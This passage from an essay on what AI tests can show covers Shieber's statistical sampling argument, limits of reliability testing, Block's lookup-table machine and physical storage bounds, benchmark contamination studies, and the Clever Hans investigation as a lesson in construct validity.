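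Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help the prover, because each coin toss is independent. The verifier knows exactly how well a prover with a false claim can do, because she designed the question so that such a prover can only guess. Someone testing arithmetic or conversation has no such guarantee and has to rely on sampling.

### Shieber's capacity argument

Block refined Turing's idea into a capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. But a judge sees replies only to the remarks she makes, and a monkey at a typewriter might produce those replies by luck. How could she infer a general capacity from a few good conversations?

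Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses a dartboard analogy to explain how a sample of conversations can give evidence about conversations that nobody has tried. Someone throws darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If three of four darts land in the red, the region might still be small, but if 75 of 100 do, it is very unlikely to cover less than half the board.

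Shieber proposes that a system has a general capacity if it succeeds on more than half of all possible inputs, including those it will never receive. He doesn't require perfection, because people also occasionally talk nonsense. The tester draws k inputs at random and passes the system if it gets at least 75 per cent of them right. A false positive occurs when a system passes despite succeeding on half of all possible inputs or fewer.

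The system most likely to cause one is right exactly half the time. On average it fails k/2 times, but to pass it must fail at most k/4 times. By a standard result called the Chernoff bound, if independent trials produce μ failures on average, the chance of getting no more than (1 − δ)μ failures is at most e^(−μδ²/2). Here μ is k/2 and δ is ½, so

P(false positive) ≤ e^(−(k/2) × (½)² / 2) = e^(−k/16).

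We can see why the chance of passing falls so fast by giving the system a score that starts at 1 and halves with each failure. The system fails each question half the time, so each question multiplies the average score by ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. After k questions the average is (¾)^k. A system that passes has failed at most k/4 times, so its score is at least (½)^(k/4). The chance of passing is therefore at most (¾)^k ÷ (½)^(k/4), or about 0.892^k, because otherwise the passing scores alone would push the average above (¾)^k. Shieber's bound, about 0.939^k, is weaker, but its general form is easy to apply to other thresholds.

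With a computer, one can also skip the bounds and add up the exact binomial probabilities of every passing score:

| Questions | Shieber's bound, e^(−k/16) | Exact chance that a system right half the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | 1 in 1.5 × 10^58 |

Shieber gives the false-positive rate for a test of 300 questions as 1 in 10^10, and repeats the figure in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). But his formula gives 1 in 140 million for 300 questions, and needs 369 to reach 1 in 10^10. He adds that at 1 in 10^10, one could test all of humanity and expect no false positives. A rate of 1 in 140 million would allow nearly 60 among eight billion people. His conclusion still holds, however, because the exact chance is far smaller than either figure.

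The same test rarely fails a capable system. One that is right on 90 per cent of all inputs has about 1 chance in 240,000 of scoring below 75 out of 100. The test distinguishes so well between systems that are right 50 per cent and 90 per cent of the time because those rates are far apart. Shieber accepts that someone might want to set the bar for a general capacity at 80 per cent, and might think that some intelligent people manage only 85. With a pass mark of 82.5 per cent, his formula requires 4,000 questions to give the same protection against false positives as 100 questions gave before.

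Shieber also writes that, once a system has scored 75 per cent, the probability that it lacks the capacity is exponentially small. His formula actually gives the probability that a system without the capacity would score so well. Suppose a tester gives 100 questions to a million machines, of which one has the capacity and the rest are right half the time. If false positives happened as often as his bound allows, about 1,900 incapable machines would pass alongside the capable one. At the exact rate, the expected number of incapable machines that pass is only 0.3. A long enough test overcomes almost any initial doubt, but the greater the doubt, the longer the test has to be.

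Despite the title of his paper, Shieber offers interactive proof only as a metaphor for the Turing test. Bradford and Wollowski (1994), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, had tried to make the connection mathematical. They showed that the test can tell humans from machines with arbitrarily high probability if human intelligence includes machine intelligence and no bounded machine can simulate it. Those assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Shieber's argument assumes much less, and it doesn't need a prover and a verifier to exchange messages. It uses the same reasoning as an opinion poll, and it is valuable because it quantifies the inductive evidence that, in Moor's view, conversation supplies.

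### When the system makes no mistakes

Suppose the sealed box gets 300 random multiplications right out of 300. It might still be wrong on some of the pairs that the tester didn't try. If it fails on a share p of all pairs, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95 per cent upper bound, she looks for the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

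For 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of the box's 100 million pairs is a million, so the box could answer all 300 of her tests correctly and still be wrong on a million pairs.

If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, then after n successes and no failures, the probability that the next n trials will all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or slightly more than half. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the next few uses will succeed, but weak evidence that another run of the same length will be free of failures.

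If the system fails some of the tests, the tester can use a binomial interval. Suppose a system gets 75 out of 100 questions right. The lower end of the exact 95 per cent interval is the success rate at which a score of 75 or more would come up only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a score of 75 or less would be equally rare. The interval runs from about 65 to 83 per cent.

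Many reports of AI tests use a quicker formula based on the bell curve, which gives 75 per cent plus or minus 8.5 points. This is close enough here, but it gives absurd results for small samples with extreme scores. If a system gets 10 out of 10, the formula gives 100 per cent plus or minus nothing, whereas an exact calculation supports only a claim of at least 74 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the quick formula makes error bars too narrow on small test sets, and recommend methods designed for small samples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.)

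A few tests can be enough to show that a system succeeds more than half the time, because a system that is right only half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five. It takes far more tests to show that a system almost never fails.

### Claims of extreme reliability

Some aircraft and nuclear systems must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) partly in response to requirements for a failure probability below 10^-9 per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

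Butler and Finelli of NASA work through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years, and they could infer little about the failure rate from a single failure.

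Testing can still take impractically long if engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

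Another hope is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Trying to measure the rate of joint failures by testing leads back to the original difficulty. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure.

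Systems that people rarely use but can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. They note that this helps little with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second, and that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

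Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up trying to establish reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Safety engineers still use statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software in the most critical class of systems, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

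How much the uncertainty from limited testing matters depends on how often people will use the system. After 1,000 right answers out of 1,000, a tester can claim a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 3,000 wrong answers daily.

### What the calculations assume

These figures all depend on the tester drawing her tasks at random from the distribution her claim is about. Shieber wants a uniform sample of all possible sequences of remarks, which he says may be infinite in number, but nobody can draw uniformly from an infinite list. If the tester limits the length of the sequences, she can draw uniformly, but nearly everything she draws will be gibberish, and a machine that always replies "Sorry, what?" would do fairly well. So she has to choose a distribution of conversations that people might have, and her result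 applies only to that distribution. If her questions cover 90 per cent of what users will ask, and the system fails on everything else, its failure rate in use will be at least 10 per cent however well it does in the test.

Human interrogators follow up weak answers, as examiners do in an oral exam, rather than drawing questions at random. Shieber notes that this could in theory make errors much rarer than his formula allows. It finds faults better than random questioning does, but the share of questions the system fails is then no longer an estimate of how often it would fail for ordinary users.

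Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, avoid sampling questions. In their game, an AI model questions a hidden partner, which is either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. A coin toss decides which, as in the graph protocol. The questioner's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds 50 per cent. This advantage has a clear statistical meaning, but it measures only how well one model can fool another, not which tasks either can do.

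The system must also stay the same during and after the test. Butler and Finelli's basic calculation assumes a constant probability of failure, and they point out that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing. If a developer updates a model after the test, the old results are evidence about the new version only to the extent that there is reason to think the update did not change the relevant ability.

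A bad grader can undermine a test of any size. Suppose a system is right half the time, and the grader accepts all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The system will score about 75 per cent, which is Shieber's pass mark, and asking more questions will only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. A tester who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for them. Using several graders also helps if their mistakes differ. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical average over a jury, because what seems human to one judge may not to another. Averaging evens out such differences, but it won't remove a prejudice that all the judges share.

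Finally, the system must not have seen the questions in advance. A system that has memorised the answers to half the questions and gets half of the others right will also score 75 per cent. In the graph protocol, a prover that can see the verifier's coin toss will win every round even if the two graphs are identical.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The formulas above also treat each question as a separate trial. This assumption often fails for AI test sets because several questions are about the same passage or piece of code. Suppose a set has 300 questions, ten on each of 30 passages. If a system that understands a passage gets all ten questions right, and otherwise gets all ten wrong, the tester has only 30 separate trials. After a perfect score, her upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

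Usually the answers within a group are only partly related. If r is the correlation between two answers in the same group and m is the number of questions in each group, grouping multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten questions to a passage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 questions give about as much information as 55 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic recommends calculating standard errors by group, and reports that this more than triples them on some popular test sets.

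Running the same test again reduces only some of the uncertainty in the result. Language models' outputs are often partly random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Miller suggests averaging the scores of several answers to each question. This reduces the noise from randomness, but not the uncertainty about whether the questions were typical.

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question of one kind right and a 10 per cent chance with each of another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. If a tester draws 100 questions at random and asks each once, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance moves the average score) is 5 percentage points. Asking each question ten times reduces it only to 4.1 points, and no number of further runs can bring it below 4. Asking 1,000 different questions once each takes the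 same number of answers but reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

Running the same questions repeatedly is more useful when the claim is about those questions. A hospital that wants to know how reliably a system answers the 100 questions on its admission form should ask each of them many times. If the hospital wants to know how the system will do on other medical questions, it should ask different ones.

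### Who can rely on the results?

A tester who has done all this properly may still find it hard to convince anyone else. In the graph protocol, the record consists of shuffled graphs and replies of "A" or "B". The verifier could write such a record herself without any prover, because she knows which graph she shuffled each time. Even someone who watches the whole session can't tell whether she kept her coin flips secret or arranged the answers with the prover beforehand.

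Shieber argues that Turing tests are non-transferable in the same way, giving proof only to the judge who asked the questions. A judge can make a weak program look impressive by sticking to topics she knows it handles well. Shieber says this is why many researchers in his field are sceptical of published transcripts, and that the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't rigged is to ask the questions oneself.

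Publishing questions with checkable answers solves only part of this problem. A reader can confirm that all 300 answers in a transcript are right, but not that the tester asked only 300 questions. A tester who asks 10,000 questions of a system that is right half the time will get about 5,000 right answers, enough for 16 perfect transcripts of that length.

One of Shieber's reviewers objected that the same is true of any scientific paper, since readers seldom repeat the experiment. Shieber agreed, but said readers trust published results because incorrect and faked ones are known to be rare. An outsider who doesn't want to rely on the tester's honesty can pick a fresh sample of questions, or have someone she trusts pick it.

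A tester also needs to know what is producing the answers. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, so that each judge has an excellent conversation with the other judge. Block had earlier made a similar point with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves against the other. The judges could catch the program by testing it one at a time, with no outside connection.

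## Could a system pass by looking up stored answers?

A tester who sees only the sealed box's display can't tell whether it works out its products or looks them up. Shieber recounts that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the same possibility about conversation in 1956, observing that someone could in principle design a machine with a stored response to every possible input. Such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but wouldn't fit our ordinary idea of thinking. Ned Block developed this argument in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, and Shieber considers it the strongest argument against treating success in the Turing test as sufficient for intelligence.

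### Block's machine

Block starts with all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less, of which there are finitely many. A very large team of programmers picks out and records every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.

When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage uses a tree instead of a list. For each remark the interrogator might make, the tree holds one reply, then branches again for each remark she might make next.

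This machine can spend an hour replying sensibly to anything anyone types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator began.

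Shieber presents the case for the Turing test as an argument with two premises: a machine that passes produces sensible replies, and anything that produces sensible replies is intelligent. Block disputes the second premise. Strengthening it to require a general *capacity* for sensible replies, as Block had suggested, doesn't answer his objection, because a lookup table has that capacity. Sampling more conversations doesn't help either, because it would only confirm that the machine can handle conversations nobody has tried, which the table can do.

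### Could the table exist?

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a table, and Block's own figures support it. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. If 50 of the 100 sentences are the interrogator's, it has about 10^750 branches, which is still far too many to store.

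Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

He also doubts that physics rules the machine out. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, he says, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures the size of electrons might do the recording. More practically, he suggests that the test could be limited to Basic English, which has 850 words. And since people misread questions, get bored and ramble, a machine might do as well as most people with a few small trees and some tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

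Block accepts that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, and that for a long enough test the machine might collapse into a black hole. He suggests that human conversation may not require a test that long. To the objection that a tester could exhaust the table by choosing the length of the test at random, he replies that people have limits too, since no human could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

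### Shieber's storage argument

Shieber calculates how long a test the table could pass. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each extra bit in what the interrogator says doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. In 1951 Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. With five characters per word, each extra word from the interrogator makes the table 2^5 = 32 times as large.

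Shieber then estimates how much information anyone could store. Storing a bit in a region much smaller than 10^-35 metres across would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. That limits storage to 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect a machine here and now is at most 15 billion light years across, with a volume of about 10^79 cubic metres. Multiplying the two gives 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200 to be safe.

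If every conversation takes up at least one bit of storage, the table is full when the number of conversations reaches 10^200. Since log₂(10^200) is about 664, this happens after roughly 670 bits of English, which Shieber gives as 670 characters or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, that is well under a minute of talk. (In Block's tree, only the interrogator's words add branches. If the machine talks for as long as she does, the conversation lasts nearer a minute and a half.)

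A large error in the storage estimate would make little difference, because the length of the test depends on the logarithm of the storage. Multiplying the storage by a thousand lets the table handle only ten more bits of conversation, or two words. Shieber also cites work in quantum gravity that limits the information in a region by its surface area, which lowers the total to about 10^120 bits, and an estimate of 10^90 bits by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Shieber uses the surface limit to answer Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, because the limit holds however finely matter divides.

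| Storage available | Words that exhaust it | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^90 bits | 60 | 18 seconds |
| 10^120 bits | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits | 133 | 40 seconds |
| 10^1200 bits | 800 | 4 minutes |

The last row shows the result if Shieber's figure of 10^200 is too small by 1,000 orders of magnitude. Even then, the lookup table couldn't store enough answers for the five minutes of questioning in Turing's prediction if the interrogator did most of the talking.

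A table as big as the universe would also be far too slow, because light from its distant entries would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay. With updated figures, his earlier method limits the conversation a table could handle to 36.6 seconds, or 37.2 if the universe were ten times older. The limit falls to about 27 seconds when signals must cross the machine in time to be useful. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre, it would be 5.6 seconds.

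Leaving conversations out of the table barely helps. With the same storage, a table that covers half of all conversations can handle ones only a single bit, or a fifth of a word, longer. One that covers a millionth of them gains about four words, but would fail almost every time. Shieber needs the sampling argument as well as the physics, because the conversations a tester has actually held would fit on a small disk, and a machine could have stored just those. Her sample is evidence about the vast number she didn't try only because she chose it unpredictably. The estimate also assumes ordinary, varied English, so a table could keep passing for longer if the interrogator sticks to greetings and remarks about the weather.

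### How resources grow

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a more general lesson in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). For a test of any fixed length, the table shows that some program would pass. Someone who thinks that computers could never pass therefore has to argue that any program able to pass would need impossible amounts of memory or time. That depends on how fast the required memory or time grows as the test gets longer. The table grows exponentially, while a program whose requirements grow polynomially, for example with the square of the length, remains practical for much longer tests.

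To multiply n-digit numbers by lookup alone, the sealed box would need a table of about 10^(2n) entries, while long multiplication takes roughly n² small steps. For four digits, the table has 100 million entries and fits easily on a laptop. For 40 digits, it has 10^80, or about one for each atom in the observable universe. So if the box correctly multiplies a random sample of 40-digit numbers, the tester can rule out a complete table without opening it. The box may still use a small table and a rule for combining its entries, but a child who has learnt her times tables and long multiplication does the same.

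Block considered a definition of intelligence that excludes methods requiring exponentially growing resources, and objected that it might exclude us. Perhaps human brains also use methods whose requirements eventually grow that fast, and manage because conversations are short. This is a good objection to the definition, but size can still be used as evidence, because a brain doesn't contain 10^200 bits, whatever methods it uses.

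### What the size argument leaves standing

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test doesn't *logically* guarantee intelligence. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think this matters only if Turing meant to define thinking. On their view, if Turing meant only that machines that do well in the game do in fact think, Block's machine is no counterexample, because it can't exist in our universe. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference this makes. It makes a considerable difference to someone who has an actual machine and wants to know what could be producing its answers.

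The size argument also doesn't apply to compact programs. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a conversation twice as long need only take about twice as much computation. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because when it appears to be doing philosophy it is only computing trajectories. He suggests that a machine could also predict a person's replies from her neurons or from a theory of her psychology.

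In 2002, Block told Shieber that the paper goes too far in making a similar claim about a robot controlled by a description of someone's psychological mechanisms. The size of these machines doesn't settle who is right about them.

A system that only relays someone else's answers needs even less storage. Block describes a chess player who copies moves between two grandmasters and has to remember only one move at a time. He uses the case to answer the objection that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", pointing out that we already discount a performance once we learn that it merely echoes someone else's.

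Shieber points out that cryptographers call this trick the "mafia fraud". An impostor who wants to pass as Peter forwards each of the checker's challenges to the real Peter and sends back his answers. Peter thinks he is proving his identity to someone else. Longer or harder questions don't expose a relay, because a real expert is answering them.

### Might the table be intelligent after all?

McDermott questions the assumption, shared by most people on both sides, that the table would be unintelligent. He first insists that it really be a table. If the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," a program that saves the name and reuses it later can merge all the branches that differ only in the name, but such savings are tiny compared with the table's total size. McDermott limits each remark to 500 characters, made up mostly of 10,000 common words, and still counts about 10^367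 possible remarks per turn. Over fifty turns, that gives about 10^18,350 possible sequences (he gives 10^17,500, apparently a slip). The table must also store how long to wait before each reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He argues that shrinking the table to a practical size would take serious research into language and knowledge, not just a few tricks, and that the result would no longer be a trivial program.

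McDermott then asks where the replies come from. If an actor types them during the test, the machine is cheating. Now suppose that a huge team of actors records a reply to every possible next remark just before the interrogator makes it. She is still talking to the actors, with a short delay. The team can work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually an hour ahead, and McDermott sees no point at which she stops talking to them. He concludes that a table written by people is only a means of talking to those people, and shouldn't count as a contestant.

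But there is another way to make the table. Suppose that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind accurately enough to be intelligent. It reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs and replies. Programmers often speed up software by doing some of its calculations in advance, and one could do this here on an absurd scale:

1. Replace "read the remark and react" with a separate instruction for each possible remark.
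2. Work out the reaction to each one beforehand, and store the reply and the updated beliefs.
3. Do the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour is up.

By the end, the program no longer uses its stored beliefs and is just a list of remarks and replies, though its behaviour has stayed the same throughout. McDermott asks at what point it stopped being intelligent, finds no plausible answer, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

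This is ingenious, but his argument about the actors counts against it. Working out the model's reactions in advance requires running the model or doing something equivalent. If running it amounts to thinking, then the thinking happened when the table was made, and the table is a recording of it, as with the actors. The two ends also differ, even without a sharp boundary between them, because nearly all the work is done during the conversation at one end and almost none at the other.

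### When the questions are known in advance

Complete lookup tables are impossible for conversations of any real length, but real tests of AI systems often use a fixed list of questions. Storing the answers to 500 questions takes very little space. Shieber's argument doesn't rule out stored answers here, because it depends on the tester choosing from a vast range of questions that the system can't predict.

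A language model can learn test answers without anyone cheating, because developers train it on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions, their answers and discussions of both. Researchers call this contamination.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, was especially vulnerable to models recalling stored answers. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public software projects, and the original fixes are public too. The model has to write a fix, which is then checked by automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported, after an audit, that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

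The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that works out its own correct fix may fail one of these problems, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass, so success on them may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

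A tester can sometimes detect memory from behaviour alone by asking a question that the system shouldn't be able to answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the text of a bug report, without the project's files, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76 per cent on SWE-bench problems, but only 53 per cent on problems from projects outside the benchmark. Programming skill alone can't easily explain this gap, but the gap isn't a direct measure of memorised answers either, because some reports contain clues to the file and a model may have learned a lot about a famous project without having seen the particular problem.

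### Private, new and varied questions

If a tester has fresh questions that are just as hard as the old ones, she can estimate how much memory contributed to the old score. Suppose a system has memorised a share m of the old answers and works out the rest with the same success rate s that it achieves on fresh questions. Its old score is then m + (1 − m)s, so

m = (old score − fresh score) / (1 − fresh score).

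Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on fresh ones that are equally hard. If it gets every memorised question right and does as well on the other old questions as on the fresh ones, it has memorised half the old answers. It is difficult, however, to find fresh questions that are equally hard.

Testers can keep the questions **private**. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* from both public code and code they obtained from private companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23 per cent of the public problems and 15 per cent of the private ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23 and 18 per cent. Contamination may account for some of the difference, but company code may also be harder to work with. Outsiders can't inspect private questions for mistakes, and the questions stop being entirely private once a tester sends them to a model that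 runs on its developer's computers.

New questions avoid this problem for a while. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out. They compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students, and used human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did suspiciously well on the 2024 problems, which had been online for longer. But the best models also did well on difficult new competitions, so memory had inflated their scores but did not fully explain them. Each new set of problems stops being a reliable test once models can train on it, so people have to keep writing more.

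A computer can produce **varied** questions much more easily, by changing the names and numbers in old ones. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues did this for problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models they tested, scored 41.9 per cent on the originals and 19.6 percentage points less on the variations. If the variations were exactly as hard as the originals, the formula above implies that it had memorised about a quarter of the original answers. The other 18 models also did worse on the variations, though the error bars overlapped for eight of them.

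Shieber's argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to test problems whose numbers are varied. A problem with six numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10^18 versions, too many to store an answer to each. But a system could store the *method* for that type of problem and fill in the new numbers. Huang, Guo and colleagues tested for this in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) by making small changes to problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the changed problems. Some of the drop may be because those problems were harder, but Huang and colleagues also found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

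## Does success show the capability that the test is named after?

A system can answer questions it has never seen before by using a different ability from the one the tester has in mind. Suppose every question in a multiplication test asks for some whole number times 10. A box that writes a zero after that number will get every question right, however many the tester makes up, but it can't multiply 23 by 34.

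Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is something like intelligence or openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asks what would justify reporting a model's score on a set of mathematics problems as if it were the model's mathematical ability, as researchers often do.

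### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He could also give the factors of 28, work out dates, spell words by tapping the row and column of each letter in a table, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14 (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*).

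Many people suspected a trick, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the usual ways of signalling to an animal, found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, in which his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

Pfungst tested Hans with some questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. To test reading, he showed Hans numerals on cards that nobody else present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones, in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on Hans being tired or uncooperative.

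| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans did unusually well in one other set of trials, getting 4 of 14 calendar questions right even though the questioner didn't know the answers. Pfungst found that the horse's keeper had been standing there and knew those four dates.

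So Hans was getting something from the people around him, and Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out whether he was getting it by sight. Hans got 89 per cent of answers right when he could see the questioner past the blinders, and 6 per cent when he couldn't. His high score when he could see the questioner shows that the blinders themselves didn't put him off. An earlier set had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peeped round them. If Pfungst had counted those as trials in which Hans saw nothing, Hans would have scored about 53 per cent without seeing the questioner, and sight would have looked much less important than it was.

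Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were making these movements. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved by no more than a fifth of a millimetre.

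Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans started tapping. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst knew the right answer, so this mistake couldn't be explained the way von Osten's supporters had explained the earlier failures, by saying that Hans could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him.

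The signal also explained details that people had taken for signs of intelligence. Questioners leaned further forward when they expected a long count, and Hans tapped faster the further they leaned, so he tapped faster when the answer was a large number. It had looked as if he wanted to finish a long task sooner. When he was wrong by one, the questioner had usually moved their head a moment too early or too late.

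In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part himself. He tapped a key while someone thought of a number, and stopped when he saw the person's head move. With one student, he stopped at the right number in 73 per cent of 90 trials. In later trials, when the student, who knew something about the movements, had become self-conscious, Pfungst's success rate fell to 20 per cent.

### Testing where explanations disagree

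Hans's record was genuine, but it came from a remarkable ability to notice small movements. Pfungst discovered this through behavioural tests, without examining Hans's brain. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer, because the two explanations predict different results when the questioner doesn't. An animal that can add will still get the sum right, but one that watches the questioner will not.

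More of the ordinary demonstrations would not have helped to decide between the two explanations, because both predict that Hans will do well in them. Even a short test can give very strong evidence if it uses questions on which the explanations predict different results. If Hans could really add with the 94 per cent accuracy that he showed in ordinary trials, and his answers were independent, the chance of his getting 3 or fewer right out of 31 would be less than 1 in 10^29.

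The same procedure works for any system:

1. List the ways in which the system could be producing its good answers.
2. Find inputs for which these explanations predict different outputs, and write the predictions down.
3. Test those inputs, mixed with ordinary ones.
4. Check that the change to the inputs doesn't cause trouble by itself, as Pfungst did when he let Hans see past the blinders.

The list is the weak point, since the tests can't expose an explanation that nobody has thought of. The September commission had ruled out the signals that trainers were known to use, and some people concluded that Hans must be thinking. Stumpf had expected to find some kind of faint whisper, because he didn't believe that a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed. Hans had been responding to the head movements all along, although people supposed that he was responding to the questions.

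### False-belief stories

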